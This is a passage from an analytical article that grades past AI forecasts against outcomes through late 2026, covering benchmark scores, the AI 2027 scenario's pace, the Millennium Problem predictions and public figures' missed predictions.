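| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

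The forecasts for the first two benchmarks were above the expert average. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Another mistake was to assume that scores rise by a fixed number of points. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds two points each time will fall far behind.

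Shorter-range forecasts by more enthusiastic people were more accurate. In early 2025, 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, predicted AI progress through the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62% predicted, 82% actual) and too high for the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88% predicted, 81% actual). They were furthest off on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion.

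### How close was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* gave dates and numbers for events most forecasts leave vague, so it is unusually easy to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each measure was moving relative to the scenario. A score of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. The combined score was about 0.65 in February 2026. In July, after more data came in, they raised it to about 0.75.

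The scenario had AI reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. That would take 51 months at 65% of the scenario's pace, until mid-2029, or 44 months at 75%, until the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real date would be somewhat later than such a calculation gives, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The predictions behind the single score varied widely in accuracy. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule at the end of 2025, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. Coding time horizons have two scores, 1.04 (on pace) and 0.66 (well behind), because the chart published with the scenario contained an error and didn't match the group's own model. The overall score also depends on how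 the predictions are averaged. When Lifland and Kokotajlo weighted every prediction equally instead of grouping them by category, their February average was already 0.75.

The authors graded their own predictions, though they published the full list of predictions and results. By September 2026, actual revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year. Todd puts Anthropic's annual revenue at about $65 billion.

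### Thirty years of mathematics in twenty-one months

Forecasters' largest recorded error is about mathematics. Armstrong and Sotala used famous open problems to illustrate that insights are harder to predict than steady work, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to guess when someone will solve one. AI forecasters did try, and many of them used the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

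| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 survey | AI solves a problem of this kind in about 2054 (median) |
| Metaculus, on a question from October 2024 | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes it by December 2035 (median) |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 that AI solves one or gives substantial help |
| Todd | 7% chance by December 2027 |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves one in 2025 |

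In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The surveyed researchers had expected this to take about 29 years, but it took 21 months. Todd reports that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The other forecasts in the table are less wrong than they look. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had only 17 forecasters, who put a quarter of their probability on dates before 2030. It also requires journal publication, which adds a delay because, according to Todd, formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave 60% by 2040, which is consistent with an early success. A single event can't refute the 7% estimate either, although Todd calls it "woefully off".

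Todd's explanation is that the gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new insights had seemed large. It turned out to be small, at least in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Forecasts that came too early

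Marcus did better on another prediction for 2025, that no AI system would complete more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The prediction appears in jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts with grades. Most of the graded predictions about 2025 overestimated AI.

Company leaders and other well-known figures have supplied several clear misses:

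- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the US rose 17% between 2014 and 2023.
- Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 Musk predicted superintelligence that year or, failing that, in 2026 "for sure".
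- Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
- Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said in 2025 that AI would probably do any screen-based job "better, faster, and cheaper" by 2026.

Mostaque forecast cost parity for all remote work, which required AI to be good enough as well as cheap. The models Epoch AI tested on its own staff's work in November 2026 weren't good enough. Musk's second forecast expires in less than four weeks.

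Amodei's prediction is harder to judge. jessicata marked it false and argued that the number of lines written was not a meaningful measure, but a commenter thought Amodei might have meant lines. By October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, so a charitable grader could say the prediction was about a year too early, which would fit Todd's rule for company leaders.

Economic predictions have erred in both directions. Forecasters greatly underestimated AI revenue in 2025, but they overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%. One popular account on X predicted in 2025 that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026,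 and reports that there hasn't been one. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion a year in revenue for the leading labs by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But five is a small sample, and the website chooses "the loudest public predictions". People who expect unremarkable progress seldom announce it. AI Impacts found a similar effect in older data, where dates in public statements were roughly a decade earlier than those that similar people gave in surveys. The misses are therefore good evidence about famous predictions but not about forecasts in general.

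### Do these errors mean that AGI forecasts are too late?

Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take about five years to reach 97%, but they reached 94% in about one. If everything took a fifth of the time LEAP's experts expect, AGI would arrive around 2031 instead of 2050.

Doing well on a benchmark is much easier than doing a whole job, partly because developers can train models on similar problems with checkable answers. Hinton's prediction shows how wide the gap can be, because a program that reads scans well doesn't replace a radiologist who also has to examine patients, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes.

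Epoch AI's survey also found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark scores no better than people who expected it later. Many in the later group foresee the same scores but consider them weaker evidence of when AI will be able to do a job, so a high score can't settle the disagreement.

The mathematics result supports the same conclusion. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, and the next year's sample expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem by about 2054. The two figures come from different people and methods, but they suggest that researchers thought solving such a problem was at least as hard for AI as doing every human task. AI has since produced a solution to such a problem but still can't do every human task. The researchers were wrong about the order as well as the speed, so their error on mathematics is a poor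 guide to their error on HLMI.

Unbiased forecasts should err in both directions, but since 2020 most errors have been underestimates. Forecasters underestimated language models in 2022 and 2023, then reasoning models, then AI's progress in mathematics. They also underestimated revenue, which is evidence that the progress was useful to customers and not limited to test scores. Since forecasters expected slower progress on nearly everything that could be checked, their dates for human-level AI, which can't be checked yet, are probably too late as well.

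This is a good argument for moving AGI dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. The errors share a few causes, so they amount to perhaps two or three independent surprises. Revenue of $100 billion a year is also only about 0.3% of US output, which is compatible with AI that helps with many jobs but can do very few of them alone. The pattern also has exceptions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared AI Impacts' 2016 survey with what had happened by 2023 and judged the survey's forecasts for 32 milestones "just right" overall.

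Forecasters have been overconfident in both directions. For *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the correct answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right.

Some forecasters have already corrected for past errors. Todd had done so by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards. Moving such a forecaster's recent date earlier because forecasts used to be too slow would correct for the same error twice.
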